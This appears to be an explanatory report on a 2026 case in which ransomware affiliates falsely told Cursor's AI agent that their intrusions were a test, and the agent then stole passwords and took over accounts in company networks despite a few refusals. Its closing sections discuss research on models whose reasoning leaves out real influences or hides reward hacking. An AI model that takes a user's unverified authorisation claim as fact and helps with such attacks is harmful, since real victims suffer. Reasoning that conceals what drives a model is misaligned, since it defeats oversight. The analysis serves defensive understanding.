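# How Russian-speaking hackers misled the Cursor AI agent into helping attack companies

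## Cursor, its AI agent and the Aurora ransomware group

In April and May 2026, Russian-speaking hackers working with the ransomware group Aurora used the AI agent in Cursor, a program for writing software, to help them break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. They falsely told the agent that the attacks were part of a test. Reuters reported the case on 27 August in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026). The security companies Gambit Security and CloudSEK published analyses the same day, based on chat logs and other files that the hackers had left exposed on a server.

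### How a coding agent works

Cursor, made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere, is a code editor, which software engineers use to write, search and change code. Its AI assistant dates from 2023, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and at first it mostly completed the next few lines of code. It has since become an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, towards a goal that a user sets.

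Cursor's documentation divides the agent into instructions, tools and a model. The instructions are standing text that guides the agent's behaviour. The tools let it search and edit files, look things up on the web, control a browser and run commands in a terminal. The model is a language model the user picks. The terminal, a window for operating a computer by typing commands, matters most in this case because it can be used to do almost anything the computer can do, including connecting to other machines.

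A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a short structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, as Cursor's *Tool Calling* explains. Cursor's software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text the model works from. A model that does this repeatedly is an agent, which Cursor's *Agents* describes as "tools in a loop". The user states a goal, the model proposes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the output, including any error messages, before proposing the next one. Cursor sets no limit on how many times this can happen within a task.

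In Cursor's example, a user asks the agent to add a dark-mode switch to a settings page. The agent searches the project for the page, reads the relevant files, drafts a plan and makes the changes, then runs tests and fixes whatever broke. The user doesn't have to say which file to open. Cursor also warns customers that agents are like fast junior developers who forget things, and that they sometimes repeat a failing approach without noticing.

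The loop also works for tasks other than programming. If the agent has a terminal on a machine connected to a company's network, and a goal such as finding an administrator's password, it can run the same cycle of command, output and next command against the network. When an attempt fails, the model uses the error message to try something else.

The user's settings determine whether a command runs immediately or waits for approval. In versions before 3.5, Cursor let users run commands in a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a command can touch), approve each one by hand, or let everything run without asking. Approval prompts protect programmers from the agent's mistakes, but they don't protect other people's networks when the user approving the commands is the attacker.

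A chat session is one continuous conversation between a user and the agent, and a new session may not include what they wrote in an earlier one. An agent that declined a request in one session may therefore receive the same request in the next with no record of having declined it.

### The toolmaker, the model maker and the user

Anysphere built Cursor, Anthropic built the model that ran in it, and the hackers supplied the agent's goals. News reports often refer to just "Cursor" or "the AI", as if a single company were behind the agent.

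Anysphere writes the agent's standing instructions, provides its tools and decides which models customers can choose. Cursor's *Available models* currently lists Cursor's own models, Grok and Composer, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which come only with the more expensive plans. Model makers keep some control because they train the model, which largely determines what it will refuse to do, and they, not Cursor, set the regions where customers cannot use it.

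Gambit identified the model in the recovered sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The Reuters story, which Claims Journal (2026) carried in full, describes Sonnet 4.5 as more basic than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Later evidence suggests that the attackers used a wider mix of models. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Sophos, which recovered files from Cursor in late August. Sophos found that the attackers used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added others, including Composer and models from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. It suggested that they made the change as they moved from building tools to carrying out break-ins. This seems slightly at odds with Gambit's account, in which Claude was already being used inside victims'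 networks in the spring. However, Sophos and Gambit may have examined different people's work, since Sophos also believes that the group passed similar AI technology on to its associates.

A refusal occurs when the agent declines a request it judges harmful or illegal. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*, an article by the editorial team of the news site it-daily, reports that the hackers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking mode", so investigators could read some of this reasoning as well as the commands that followed it.

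Nobody has established how many people typed the instructions to Cursor. Reuters wrote of "one or more" hackers, while CloudSEK attributes the files on the server to a single operator. This report uses "the hackers" to mean whoever typed the instructions, whether one person or several.

The Reuters headline mentions SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which bought Cursor in 2026. In April SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). In June it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and the deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX wanted a coding agent strong enough to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Nusca's *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor sells access to Anthropic's models while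 competing with Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code.

The chat logs run from 8 April to 21 May, before SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX had owned the company for less than two weeks when the story appeared. Cursor says the acquisition process began in April, when it announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI division to speed up the training of its models. Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

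### How a ransomware group earns its money

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Many groups also copy the files before encrypting them, so they can threaten to leak them. A company that can restore everything from backups may still pay to keep its contracts and customer records private.

Before deploying ransomware, attackers have to break into the company's network, which usually takes several steps. A stolen login for the company's VPN is often enough to get in. A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that lets a remote user work as if inside an organisation's network, so attackers with an employee's VPN password start with roughly the employee's access. Next, they do reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines, accounts and permissions exist in the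 network. They then look for an account with wider powers, ideally an administrator's, because an administrator can reach the machines worth copying and encrypting. The hackers gave Cursor's agent work from the middle of this sequence. Coker (2026), in *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, lists reconnaissance and exploitation, the use of weaknesses to gain further access, among the agent's tasks. According to Sophos, people kept control of the initial entry and the ransomware itself.

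Ransomware groups often divide the work. A core group maintains the encrypting software and its supporting systems, and affiliates use that software in break-ins and share the ransom with the group. Other criminals, called access brokers, only sell access to a network. CloudSEK (2026) argues with high confidence that the person behind the exposed files was an Aurora affiliate rather than a broker. The files covered the whole course of an attack, from stolen passwords to a copy of Aurora's encryptor ready for use. Victims appeared on Aurora's leak site between two weeks and a couple of months after the affiliate's recorded access to them. This timing suggests that one person carried out the attacks from start to finish, although a quick sale to a partner could produce a similar gap.

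A leak site is a website where a ransomware group names its victims and publishes their data. A listing typically means that the hackers demanded a ransom and did not get it, as Reuters noted about Bayou Title, a Louisiana insurer on Aurora's site. Because victims who pay tend not to be listed, leak sites undercount the companies a group has attacked. Only about one in five of the victims CloudSEK confirmed had been listed.

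CloudSEK also viewed the negotiations using a key it recovered from the encryptor. In the case it examined, the affiliate began with a demand and a deadline tied to public disclosure, and the victim eventually settled. The wallet that received the payment held 7 bitcoin when CloudSEK checked, which CloudSEK believed had come from several victims.

Aurora's payments did not follow the fixed split between affiliate and core group that accounts of ransomware usually assume. CloudSEK, working with the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, found that the smaller share ranged from 21 to 46 per cent and that no ratio repeated. Its human sources said that the affiliate negotiates the cut for each victim, partly based on the size of the ransom. The sample is small, and money from both shares was later mixed in the same accounts, so CloudSEK acknowledges that the payments may not divide cleanly between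 two parties.

### What is known of Aurora

Aurora, which also writes its name Aur0ra, began claiming victims around April 2026. Sophos tracks it as GOLD OGRE. AI is only one of its methods. Vali Cyber, a security vendor, describes an Aurora intrusion in August 2026 in which the attackers flooded a company with email and then phoned, posing as the company's IT support staff.

There is good evidence that the hackers spoke Russian. CloudSEK found that everything the affiliate had personally written, from attack plans in Cursor to notes on the tools, was in Russian. Sophos found commands that someone had started typing with the keyboard still set to Cyrillic, a mistake that a person who doesn't normally write in that alphabet would be unlikely to make. The affiliate's target lists also excluded every address range and web domain belonging to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association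 of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. Researchers often interpret such omissions as self-protection, on the theory that police in those countries are less interested in criminals who only attack foreigners.

This evidence supports calling the hackers Russian-speaking, but it doesn't establish their nationality or location. Russian is a working language well beyond Russia, and avoiding CIS targets would make equal sense for someone living in any CIS member state.

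### What makes a penetration test lawful

The hackers' cover story was based on a real profession, penetration testing. A penetration test is an attack on a system, with its owner's permission and within agreed limits, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Companies hire specialist firms for this or employ their own testers. A red team exercise is a broader version in which the testers imitate a real adversary over a longer period, often without warning most of the staff whose defences they are testing.

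Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. An IT manager can usually authorize testing of the company's own servers, but perhaps not of machines it rents from a hosting provider. The company and the testers then put the scope in writing, listing the systems and accounts the testers may attack and the dates when they may do so. They also agree on rules of engagement, which might forbid anything likely to knock a factory's computers offline, name a person to call if something goes wrong, and specify how to handle any confidential data the testers find.

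These papers matter because of computer crime law. The United States' Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, an offence likewise depends on whether access was unauthorised and whether the person knew it. A tester who follows the contract commits no offence by guessing a password on a server within its scope, but may well commit one by doing the same to a server outside it.

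Security testers have to take the same actions as criminals. A client who wants to know whether an intruder could get from one stolen password to the administrator's account learns little unless the tester tries it. Testers map networks, look for carelessly stored passwords and use known flaws to get into machines. Much of this work is slow and repetitive, the sort people now give to AI agents. A tester might reasonably ask an agent to find any working administrator account on a network.

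Penetration testers and criminal hackers also use some of the same tools. CloudSEK found that most of the attack code in the Aurora affiliate's files consisted of unaltered copies of public demonstrations, some of which still credited their original authors. Arete's *ARTEX Pentesting Platform Abused by Cybercriminals* describes an FBI notice about criminals using ARTEX, an open-source AI system for penetration testing that turns plain-language directions into commands.

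Even caution is not a reliable sign of honest work. The hackers told Cursor's agent not to lock users out of their accounts, according to the it-daily article. A professional tester could give the same order to avoid disrupting the client's work, and an intruder could give it to avoid being noticed. Only the tester has an agreement with the network's owner, and a terminal command doesn't show whether such an agreement exists.

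## How the records were found and what each investigation counted

### The open server

Most of what is known about the Cursor sessions comes from a server that the hackers mistakenly left on the internet without a password. Anyone who found its address could read and copy the files. CloudSEK describes the exposed folder as the affiliate's home directory, which on a Linux computer holds one user's documents, settings and command history. CloudSEK doesn't explain how the folder became public. Such exposures often happen when someone starts a simple file-sharing program to move a file between two machines, accidentally shares the whole folder and forgets to switch the program off.

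The affiliate kept a separate set of results for each organisation and named the files consistently. The directory still held stolen passwords and login tickets, which let a user reach other machines without typing the password again, along with maps of the victims' networks. It also held Aurora's encryptor, a history of the commands the affiliate had typed, and the logs of the chats with Cursor's agent.

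Reuters found part of the chat data still online in July, according to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*, an updated version of the Reuters story. The last chat in the Reuters account dates from 21 May, so for weeks other criminals could have taken the stolen passwords, although neither Reuters nor CloudSEK reports that any did.

That risk made it urgent to warn the victims. Before publishing, CloudSEK began notifying the organisations that Aurora had not yet named on its leak site, or their national computer emergency response teams, which handle serious cyber incidents. It delayed its report until 27 August to give them time, and said it would not identify victims whose cases were not already public. CloudSEK doesn't say how many organisations it reached, or whether any had already noticed the intruder.

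### What each investigator worked from

Gambit told Reuters that it discovered the campaign by finding the server. It based its count of ten organisations on a review of 28 chat sessions between the hackers and Cursor's agent. CloudSEK reports that the hackers did far more AI-assisted work on one victim than on the others. Gambit also examined the Linux version of Aurora's encryptor and traced a second group of attacks that it thinks an Aurora member carried out.

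CloudSEK examined more of the server than Gambit did. It used the command history and saved results to reconstruct whole attacks, including those that did not involve AI, which is the main reason it counted more victims. It also used evidence from outside the directory, including the ransom negotiation, payment records and its human sources.

Reuters read portions of the chat data itself, so it wasn't limited to the lines a security company chose to quote. From the logs, it could identify companies that Gambit had left unnamed and describe the tone of the exchanges, in which the hacker gave terse orders and the agent sent cheerful, emoji-filled replies. The first version of the Reuters story, *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX’s Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (Satter, 2026), cites Gambit but not CloudSEK. Its headline already gave the figure of seven companies, so that figure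 can't have come from CloudSEK's report.

Sophos later worked from different files, the Cursor records it recovered in late August. Markovic reports that in some of the networks Sophos examined, the agents gained control of the domain, the system through which a company manages its user accounts and computers. Aurora later named three of those victims on its leak site. They may be among the four listed victims that CloudSEK counted, but neither company's findings show whether they are.

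### Whether Gambit and CloudSEK examined the same server

News reports differ on how the two companies' investigations are related. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) calls them independent analyses of the group's exposed infrastructure. Markovic writes that both companies apparently used the same open directory. Vali Cyber's timeline of the group mentions only one exposed affiliate directory, then notes that the two companies published on the same day. The security company UVCyber describes Gambit's work as a separate investigation that found ten "additional" targets.

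The technical details that the companies published suggest a shared source. Security firms usually publish a list of indicators, such as the network addresses an attacker used, with their reports so that other companies can search their own records for them. Gambit's list appears in Gurucul's *Aurora ransomware targets ESXi, abuses Cursor Agent for exploitation*. It includes at least five of the eight addresses that CloudSEK published, some of them for servers that CloudSEK says the affiliate rented. Both lists also contain the same fingerprint for the Linux encryptor. A fingerprint is a long number calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character would produce a different number, so both companies had exactly the same program.

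The matching encryptor proves little by itself, because Aurora could have given the same file to several affiliates. The addresses are better evidence. One affiliate could still have used several servers and left more than one open, with Gambit finding one and CloudSEK another. But both companies had Cursor chat logs from the same hackers in the same year, so a single open directory is the simplest explanation. Gambit's list has at least a dozen addresses that CloudSEK's lacks, some of which may belong to the second group of attacks.

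If the server was the same, the two companies analyzed the same evidence independently. Their agreement about what the files contain shows that neither misread them badly, but it doesn't establish that the files are genuine, since a forgery would have fooled both.

### What the victim counts include

Published accounts of the case give at least seven different numbers of organisations. Most of the differences arise because the investigators set out to count different things.

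| Number | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 | Reuters, in Ynetnews | Companies the hackers broke into with some help from Cursor's agent |
| 10 | Gambit, according to Coker | Organisations the hackers used the agent against |
| More than 20 | CloudSEK | Organisations the affiliate compromised, with or without AI, in nine countries |
| 17 | CloudSEK | Organisations, out of the 20 or more, where the affiliate gained deep access |
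| 4 | CloudSEK | Organisations, out of the 20 or more, that Aurora later named on its leak site |
| 8 | Gambit, according to Coker | Organisations targeted in a second group of attacks, linked to Aurora with medium confidence |
| 33 | Ransomware.live, according to The Hacker News | Victims on a public list covering the whole Aurora group |

The seven companies in the Reuters story are probably among Gambit's ten. Reuters saw only part of the chat data and wrote "at least" seven, so it could have missed three. Some of the gap may also come from wording, since The Hacker News calls the ten "targets" while Coker calls them "victims", and a company can be a target without the attack succeeding. That difference may be small here, because Coker reports that the hackers gave the agent stolen logins or an existing way into the network, so they had some access before it began.

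CloudSEK's larger number also needs careful reading, because CloudSEK describes an affiliate in one place as "active against" more than twenty organisations and in another as having "compromised" them. The affiliate's results also varied widely. At one food company the affiliate took over the whole domain, whereas the entry for waste management records only that some stolen logins worked. The seventeen cases of deep access, in which the affiliate either controlled the domain or could operate a machine inside the network as if sitting in front of it, are therefore a better guide to serious break-ins.

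CloudSEK left out at least one of the affiliate's failed break-in attempts, at an organisation that a different ransomware group had breached about a year earlier. It also left a handful of victims out of the breakdown by country because it could not identify them, so the victims may come from more than nine countries. The United States had the most victims, and manufacturing was the largest sector. CloudSEK saw no sign that the affiliate preferred any industry, and concluded that the affiliate took whatever access became available.

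Adding the numbers together would count some companies twice. The total would be 38 if UVCyber's word "additional" were taken literally and Gambit's ten were added to CloudSEK's twenty and the eight from the second group of attacks. If the ten come from the same directory, most or all of them are already in CloudSEK's total. CloudSEK's figure also can't replace Gambit's because, as Reuters noted, CloudSEK did not work out how many of its victims the affiliate had compromised with the help of AI.

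The eight organisations in the second group were in Israel, Germany, Austria, Spain, the United States and Argentina. Coker writes that the attackers "targeted" them but doesn't report that the attackers used Cursor against them. Analysts use "medium confidence" when the evidence supports a conclusion but doesn't rule out others. These eight shouldn't be added to the victims of the AI-assisted attacks, and it isn't clear whether any of them also appear in CloudSEK's count.

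The public list on Ransomware.live tracks what ransomware groups claim, and its total covers every Aurora affiliate. Vali Cyber gives the same figure of 33 for 2 September. BushidoToken (2026), in *UK Cybercrime Journal*, explains the weakness of such counts in an analysis of another ransomware group, TheGentlemen. Leak sites miss victims who settle quietly, and they can contain unverified claims or data that leaked from a third party rather than the company named.

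Even so, the list helps show how incomplete the public record is. CloudSEK found that a single affiliate had at least sixteen victims that Aurora had not listed by late August. If every entry on the public list is genuine, those sixteen bring the number of organisations that Aurora had attacked to nearly fifty. The affiliates whose files nobody has found presumably have unlisted victims too.

### The companies Reuters identified

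Reuters identified six of the victims and named four. Christeyns, a Belgian chemical company in Ghent, makes hygiene and cleaning products. Teckentrup is a German manufacturer of garage doors. The Helideck Certification Agency, in Scotland, inspects helicopter landing sites, and Bayou Title advertises itself as the largest title insurer in Louisiana. Reuters described the other two only as an Argentine pharmaceutical distributor and an Italian manufacturer. It said nothing about the seventh company.

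None of the six responded to requests for comment. Companies often stay silent after a break-in, sometimes on the advice of lawyers or insurers, so their silence neither confirms nor contradicts the story. The public account of what happened inside their networks therefore comes entirely from the attackers' side. Nobody has published a victim's own record of when the intruder got in, what they took or how the company got them out.

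Bayou Title is the only one of the six that Reuters reported finding on Aurora's leak site. The Hacker News places the 33 publicly listed victims in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Britain. Belgium, Italy and Argentina are not among those countries, which suggests that Aurora had not listed the victims there by the end of August. Those companies may have paid, the hackers may never have got far enough to demand a ransom, or negotiations may still have been going on.

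### When the hackers used Cursor

Reuters dates the chat logs from 8 April to 21 May 2026, but Coker, summarising Gambit's study, gives 8 April to 26 May. Gambit may have had later sessions than the portions Reuters read, or it may have included activity it found in other files. One of the dates could also be a mistake. In both accounts, the hackers used the agent from 8 April until at least 21 May.

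CloudSEK's chronology is harder to fit with the others. The files it examined cover April to July, and it writes that Cursor was in active use "in the final weeks". Taken literally, this means June or July, later than any date Reuters or Coker gives. CloudSEK does not date the individual chats. It may have meant the final weeks of one part of the record, or the affiliate may have kept using Cursor into the summer in sessions that Gambit did not count. The files Sophos recovered in late August make continued use plausible, although the hackers could have written them long before.

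CloudSEK concludes that the affiliate was "increasingly leaning on" AI to plan each new attack. If most of the chats date from April and May, the first half of the record, they don't show a growing reliance on AI. Reuters took its dates from the logs, so they deserve more weight than CloudSEK's looser phrase. To support its claim of a trend, CloudSEK would need to publish evidence from the later months, which it has not done.

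### How far the records can be trusted

The logs have an advantage over most evidence about cybercrime because the hackers did not write them for anyone to read. Criminals exaggerate on leak sites to frighten victims into paying, but these hackers had no such motive when typing orders to a coding agent. The logs are therefore strong evidence of what the hackers asked for and how the agent replied, but not of the hackers' real purpose, since they lied to the agent about it.

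There are also good reasons to think the files are genuine. CloudSEK found that the ransom note inside the encryptor matched Aurora's published note character for character, and that the encryptor's key opened a real negotiation. Four organisations in the affiliate's files later appeared on Aurora's leak site with matching details. A forger would have needed to know in advance which organisations Aurora would name. These checks also strengthen the case that the hackers belonged to Aurora. CloudSEK's human sources confirmed that the affiliate avoided targets in the CIS, one of the signs that the hackers were Russian-speaking. It is less certain that one person did the work, because several people can share a server account.

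The agent's own messages need the most caution. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, which covers a later case, Sela (2026), director of threat intelligence at Gambit, separates three kinds of evidence: stolen data and tools from the attacker's server, signs of the break-ins that Gambit had verified on the victims' websites, and logs containing the AI's claims about what it had done. The same distinctions are useful here. A stolen password file on the server shows that the affiliate obtained the passwords, but a message from the agent shows only that the model produced it. For example, when the agent told the hackers that an attack on Teckentrup had a very high chance of success, it was making a prediction, which doesn't show whether the attack worked.

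The chats omit much of what happened. The hackers could have used other tools or other computers, or spoken to partners by phone. Reuters could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether each one led to stolen data and a ransom demand. The sample is also unusual because it comes from hackers careless enough to leave their files in the open. More careful criminals may use AI agents differently, and investigators are less likely to see their logs.

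Gambit and CloudSEK both sell security services, and a report about criminals with AI agents is good advertising for them. That is a reason to be careful with judgements that nobody outside the companies has checked, such as CloudSEK's suggestion that the real scale of the attacks is "still wider" or Gambit's estimate of how much time the agent saved the hackers. Their commercial interest does not cast doubt on the number of chat sessions or the quoted messages, some of which Reuters could compare with the logs.

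## What the chat logs show about the false test claim

Gambit says the hackers got Cursor's agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations, including stealing passwords and taking over important accounts, by falsely claiming the hacking was part of a simulation. The agent sometimes refused, but in at least one session its written reasoning included the false claim as a reason to go ahead.

### What the hackers told the agent

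The Reuters story in Ynetnews quotes some of the hackers' orders but only paraphrases the false claim, and the paraphrases differ. Gambit's report says the hacker claimed to be running a simulation, while Gambit's Eyal Sela told Reuters that the hacker had called it a test. Markovic said that in the files Sophos recovered in August, the attackers described their break-ins as authorised red team work or diagnostic testing.

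In a simulation, the network is a mock-up that no business depends on. A red team exercise takes place on a real network and is lawful only with the owner's permission. Diagnostic testing suggests something milder, such as an administrator checking that the company's own systems work. If the agent accepted the simulation story, it had little reason to worry about harming anyone, but under the red team story it would still have had to consider which machines the owner had agreed to include.

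In one example from Sophos's files, an operator wrote that a company's Windows network needed testing and offered to set up a connection and user accounts for the agent. As Markovic reports it, the message didn't say who owned the network or who had asked for the test, so the model would have to fill in those details itself.

Investigators had seen this cover story before. Sophos's Rafe Pilling said in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) that attackers had falsely claimed to be doing red team work in a number of cases over the past year.

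### How often the agent refused

Sela told Reuters that the agent refused requests it deemed harmful or illegal "a handful of times". By Sela's account, the refusals almost never held.

Dividing the handful of refusals by the hundreds of malicious operations would make the agent look more compliant than it was. The agent turned each of the hackers' requests into a series of commands, so one request to map a network could produce dozens of operations.

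Counting by session is a little fairer. If "a handful" means about five refusals, each in a different session, the agent refused something in roughly 18 per cent of the 28 sessions, or less if some sessions had several refusals. A proper refusal rate would need the number of requests, which Reuters doesn't give.

Sela's figure also depends on what counts as a refusal. Models often do something in between, such as completing part of a task, adding a warning or offering a tamer alternative. Other requests failed for technical reasons, not because of the model's safeguards. Coker reports, for example, that some tasks ended with only a list of failed attempts.

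The few refusals show that the model could classify some of these requests as harmful using only what was in the session, so a complete failure to recognise hacking can't explain the rest of its behaviour. The content of each request probably mattered too. Coker quotes the order "tell me what rights the user has", which network administrators routinely need to know, while an order to find any working passwords is harder to explain innocently.

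### The reasoning the agent wrote

Reuters quotes one sentence of the agent's reasoning from the logs: "This is a test environment, so it is legal." The agent concludes that the attack was legal because the systems weren't real. That conclusion depends on the systems' owner having consented to the attack, which the agent doesn't mention in the quoted sentence.

The hackers' word could not establish any of the three. They had the most to gain from a false answer, and the agent had no contract, no message from the owner and no other way to check. A more accurate sentence would have begun "The user says this is a test environment". The agent stated the user's claim as fact and left out its source, which was the main reason to doubt it.

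Even if the first claim had been true, the other two would not have followed. Software companies commonly keep a separate copy of their product, called a test environment, where engineers can try out changes without disturbing customers. This copy still belongs to the company, so a stranger who breaks into it has accessed someone else's computer without permission. American and British computer crime laws make no general exception for computers that their owners use for testing. The copy may also contain real customer records, or passwords that work on the live system.

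People who build practice networks usually attack their own, so "it's a test environment" and "I'm allowed to do this" tend to be true together. In penetration testing, though, clients often want testers to attack the systems their business runs on, because criminals will go after those. An attack on a real network can therefore be lawful, and attacking a mock-up without permission can still be a crime.

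Consent comes much closer to making an attack legal, but only within the agreed scope. An agent moving through a network can leave that scope with a single command, so one judgement at the start of a session can't cover everything that follows.

The faulty inference may come from ordinary programming. Programmers often mention test environments, usually their own, and a coding agent that required proof of ownership every time would be tiresome to use. When programmers say that a system is only a test environment, they normally mean that a mistake there won't do much damage. The agent's reasoning treated the phrase as evidence that the user had permission.

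Max Gannon, who manages the cyber intelligence team at the security company Cofense, made a related criticism to the news site Cybernews. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* paraphrases him as saying that the attackers simply told the agent the hack was a test, and that the agent convinced itself of this and assumed that a test environment made the activity legal. Gannon took this as a reminder that a convincing story can undermine guardrails aimed at malicious keywords or requests.

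The first part of that comment fits the quoted sentence well if "convinced itself" means only that the model's own text went further than the user's claim. It is less clear that the story was convincing. Reuters describes the hackers' orders as terse, and neither Reuters nor Coker mentions a forged contract, a named client or any other supporting detail, so the agent may have relied on little more than the user's word.

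The exact wording of the agent's reasoning shouldn't be read too closely, because it may be a translation. CloudSEK found that the affiliate wrote in Russian, so someone probably translated the hackers' orders for publication, and the agent may have been reasoning in Russian too. If so, "legal" could stand for a word closer to "legitimate", which would make the sentence less of a legal opinion, but the owner's consent would still be missing.

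### What could have contradicted the claim

The agent had more evidence than the hackers' word. It was working inside the networks of real companies, including Teckentrup and an Argentine pharmaceutical distributor. Company and employee names usually appear throughout such networks, in email addresses, account lists and machine names. Cursor's agent can also search the web, so if the hackers had left that tool on, it could have checked whether a German garage door manufacturer called Teckentrup existed.

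Finding a real company would have made a simulation less likely but not impossible. Practice networks can imitate a company in some detail, with invented staff and files, and students often connect to them through a VPN, as the agent did in Argentina. It would be more unusual for a practice network to copy a real manufacturer's name and staff. But finding a real company would not have shown whether it had consented, since real companies hire penetration testers.

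The hackers' demands were also a warning sign. They wrote, "We need any administrator account," a line from Gambit's report that Satter also quotes. A penetration tester normally lists weaknesses for the client to repair, so they need to record which account was vulnerable and why, while an intruder only needs an account that works. The word "any" also sets no limits, whereas a tester's agreement would normally list what is in scope.

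A student in a practice network or a red team imitating an intruder might well give the same order, so it doesn't prove a crime. The order is more suspicious when nobody has given the agent a scope, a client's name or someone to call if a server fails. Honest users also leave out these details, especially when they're in a hurry, so their absence is a better reason for the agent to ask questions than to assume a crime.

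The hackers also ordered the agent to be careful. According to the it-daily article, they told it not to lock users out, add new computers to a victim's domain, or use one particular way of copying password data. In Sophos's files, an operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try "less noisy" methods, meaning ones less likely to set off alarms. All these orders could come from a lawful tester as well as a criminal, since a client may want to know whether its security staff would notice a quiet intruder.

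These careful orders made more sense on a real network than in a simulation. A simulation has no employees who would lose work when an account locks, and usually no security team to notice suspicious activity. Some exercises do include simulated defenders, so the orders could still have fit the test claim. The agent's quoted reasoning was wrong about whether the network was real, but the published accounts don't establish whether that reasoning and the orders came from the same session.

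Sophos's files include another order, for an agent to find the victim's backup servers, storage devices and virtualisation systems, which let one machine do the work of many. Ransomware groups look for these because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay. Testers look for them too, since a client would want to know if an intruder could reach its backups. The order therefore shows that the victim's ability to recover was at stake, but it is weaker evidence of whether a criminal or a tester gave it.

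The most revealing pattern may have been the range of targets across the sessions. The hackers used the agent against ten organisations in about seven weeks, and the ones Reuters identified had little in common. A busy testing firm could have such varied clients, but ten unrelated networks with no sign of a contract for any of them would be much more suspicious than one. An agent that started each session afresh might never have seen the full list.

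The hackers' use of Russian would have been a poor clue that they were lying about the test. Russian-speaking security testers work in many countries, and a model that treated the language as a sign of crime would wrongly turn away many people.

The agent had fairly good reasons to doubt that the networks were mock-ups, but much less evidence about whether the owners had agreed to a test. Nothing Reuters quotes from the sessions came from an owner. A more careful model could at most have asked whether the owners had agreed, and the answer would also have come from the hackers.

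### Whether the claim changed what the agent did

Gambit interpreted the agent's reasoning as showing the cover story overriding its safeguards in real time. If so, the model would have refused some of the work without the false test claim. Another possibility is that the model was already likely to do what the hackers asked, and the claim only gave it a justification to write down. In that case, it would have done the same work without the claim, giving another reason or none, and a safeguard that caught every false test claim would have stopped very little.

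The refusals support Gambit's reading for at least some requests, because the model declined some of what the hackers wanted and later went along with the work. However, a language model's replies are partly random, so the same request can get different answers. Compliance after a refusal doesn't by itself prove that the false test claim caused the model to comply.

On the other hand, the agent did a great deal of work without refusing, which suggests that it may not have needed the false test claim, especially for routine tasks. A model trained to help administrators and programmers has no obvious reason to refuse to list a user's rights, with or without a cover story. CloudSEK's report may also be weak evidence for this reading, since it describes the affiliate using Cursor to plan attacks but mentions neither a test claim nor a refusal. However, CloudSEK focused mostly on the affiliate's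 methods and payments, and may have left such details out.

Neither Reuters nor Coker gives a session-by-session account of when the hackers made the claim, which would help in judging its effect. If they made it in only some sessions and the agent did equally harmful work in the others, the agent evidently didn't need the claim for that work. If they made it at the start of every session, the few refusals happened despite it, and the logs contain no sessions without the claim for comparison.

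Gambit's best evidence is the quoted reasoning, where the model gave the test environment as the reason for its actions. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what actually drives its behaviour.

Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Its researchers gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. The explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

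One type of hint told the model that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a system. When Claude used this hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint 41 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for R1. In the other cases, the reasoning gave a different account of how the model had reached the answer.

These figures measure how often a model's reasoning leaves out a real influence. The Cursor case raises nearly the reverse problem, where the agent's reasoning did mention the test claim and the question is whether that claim had any influence. A low rate of mentioning hints doesn't imply that the influences a model does mention are usually false.

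A closer comparison comes from another part of the Anthropic study, in which researchers trained models on questions with a flawed scoring system that rewarded a particular wrong answer whenever a clue pointed to it. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. In some cases they wrote a false argument for why the wrong answer was right. That argument clearly wasn't the cause of the answer, since the models had learned to choose that answer for the reward. If the second reading is correct, the Cursor logs should show the same pattern.

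Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Google reports that the shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention shortcuts, and Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A model trained under similar pressure might also learn to write acceptable-sounding reasons for harmful work, though that would go further than leaving shortcuts unmentioned.

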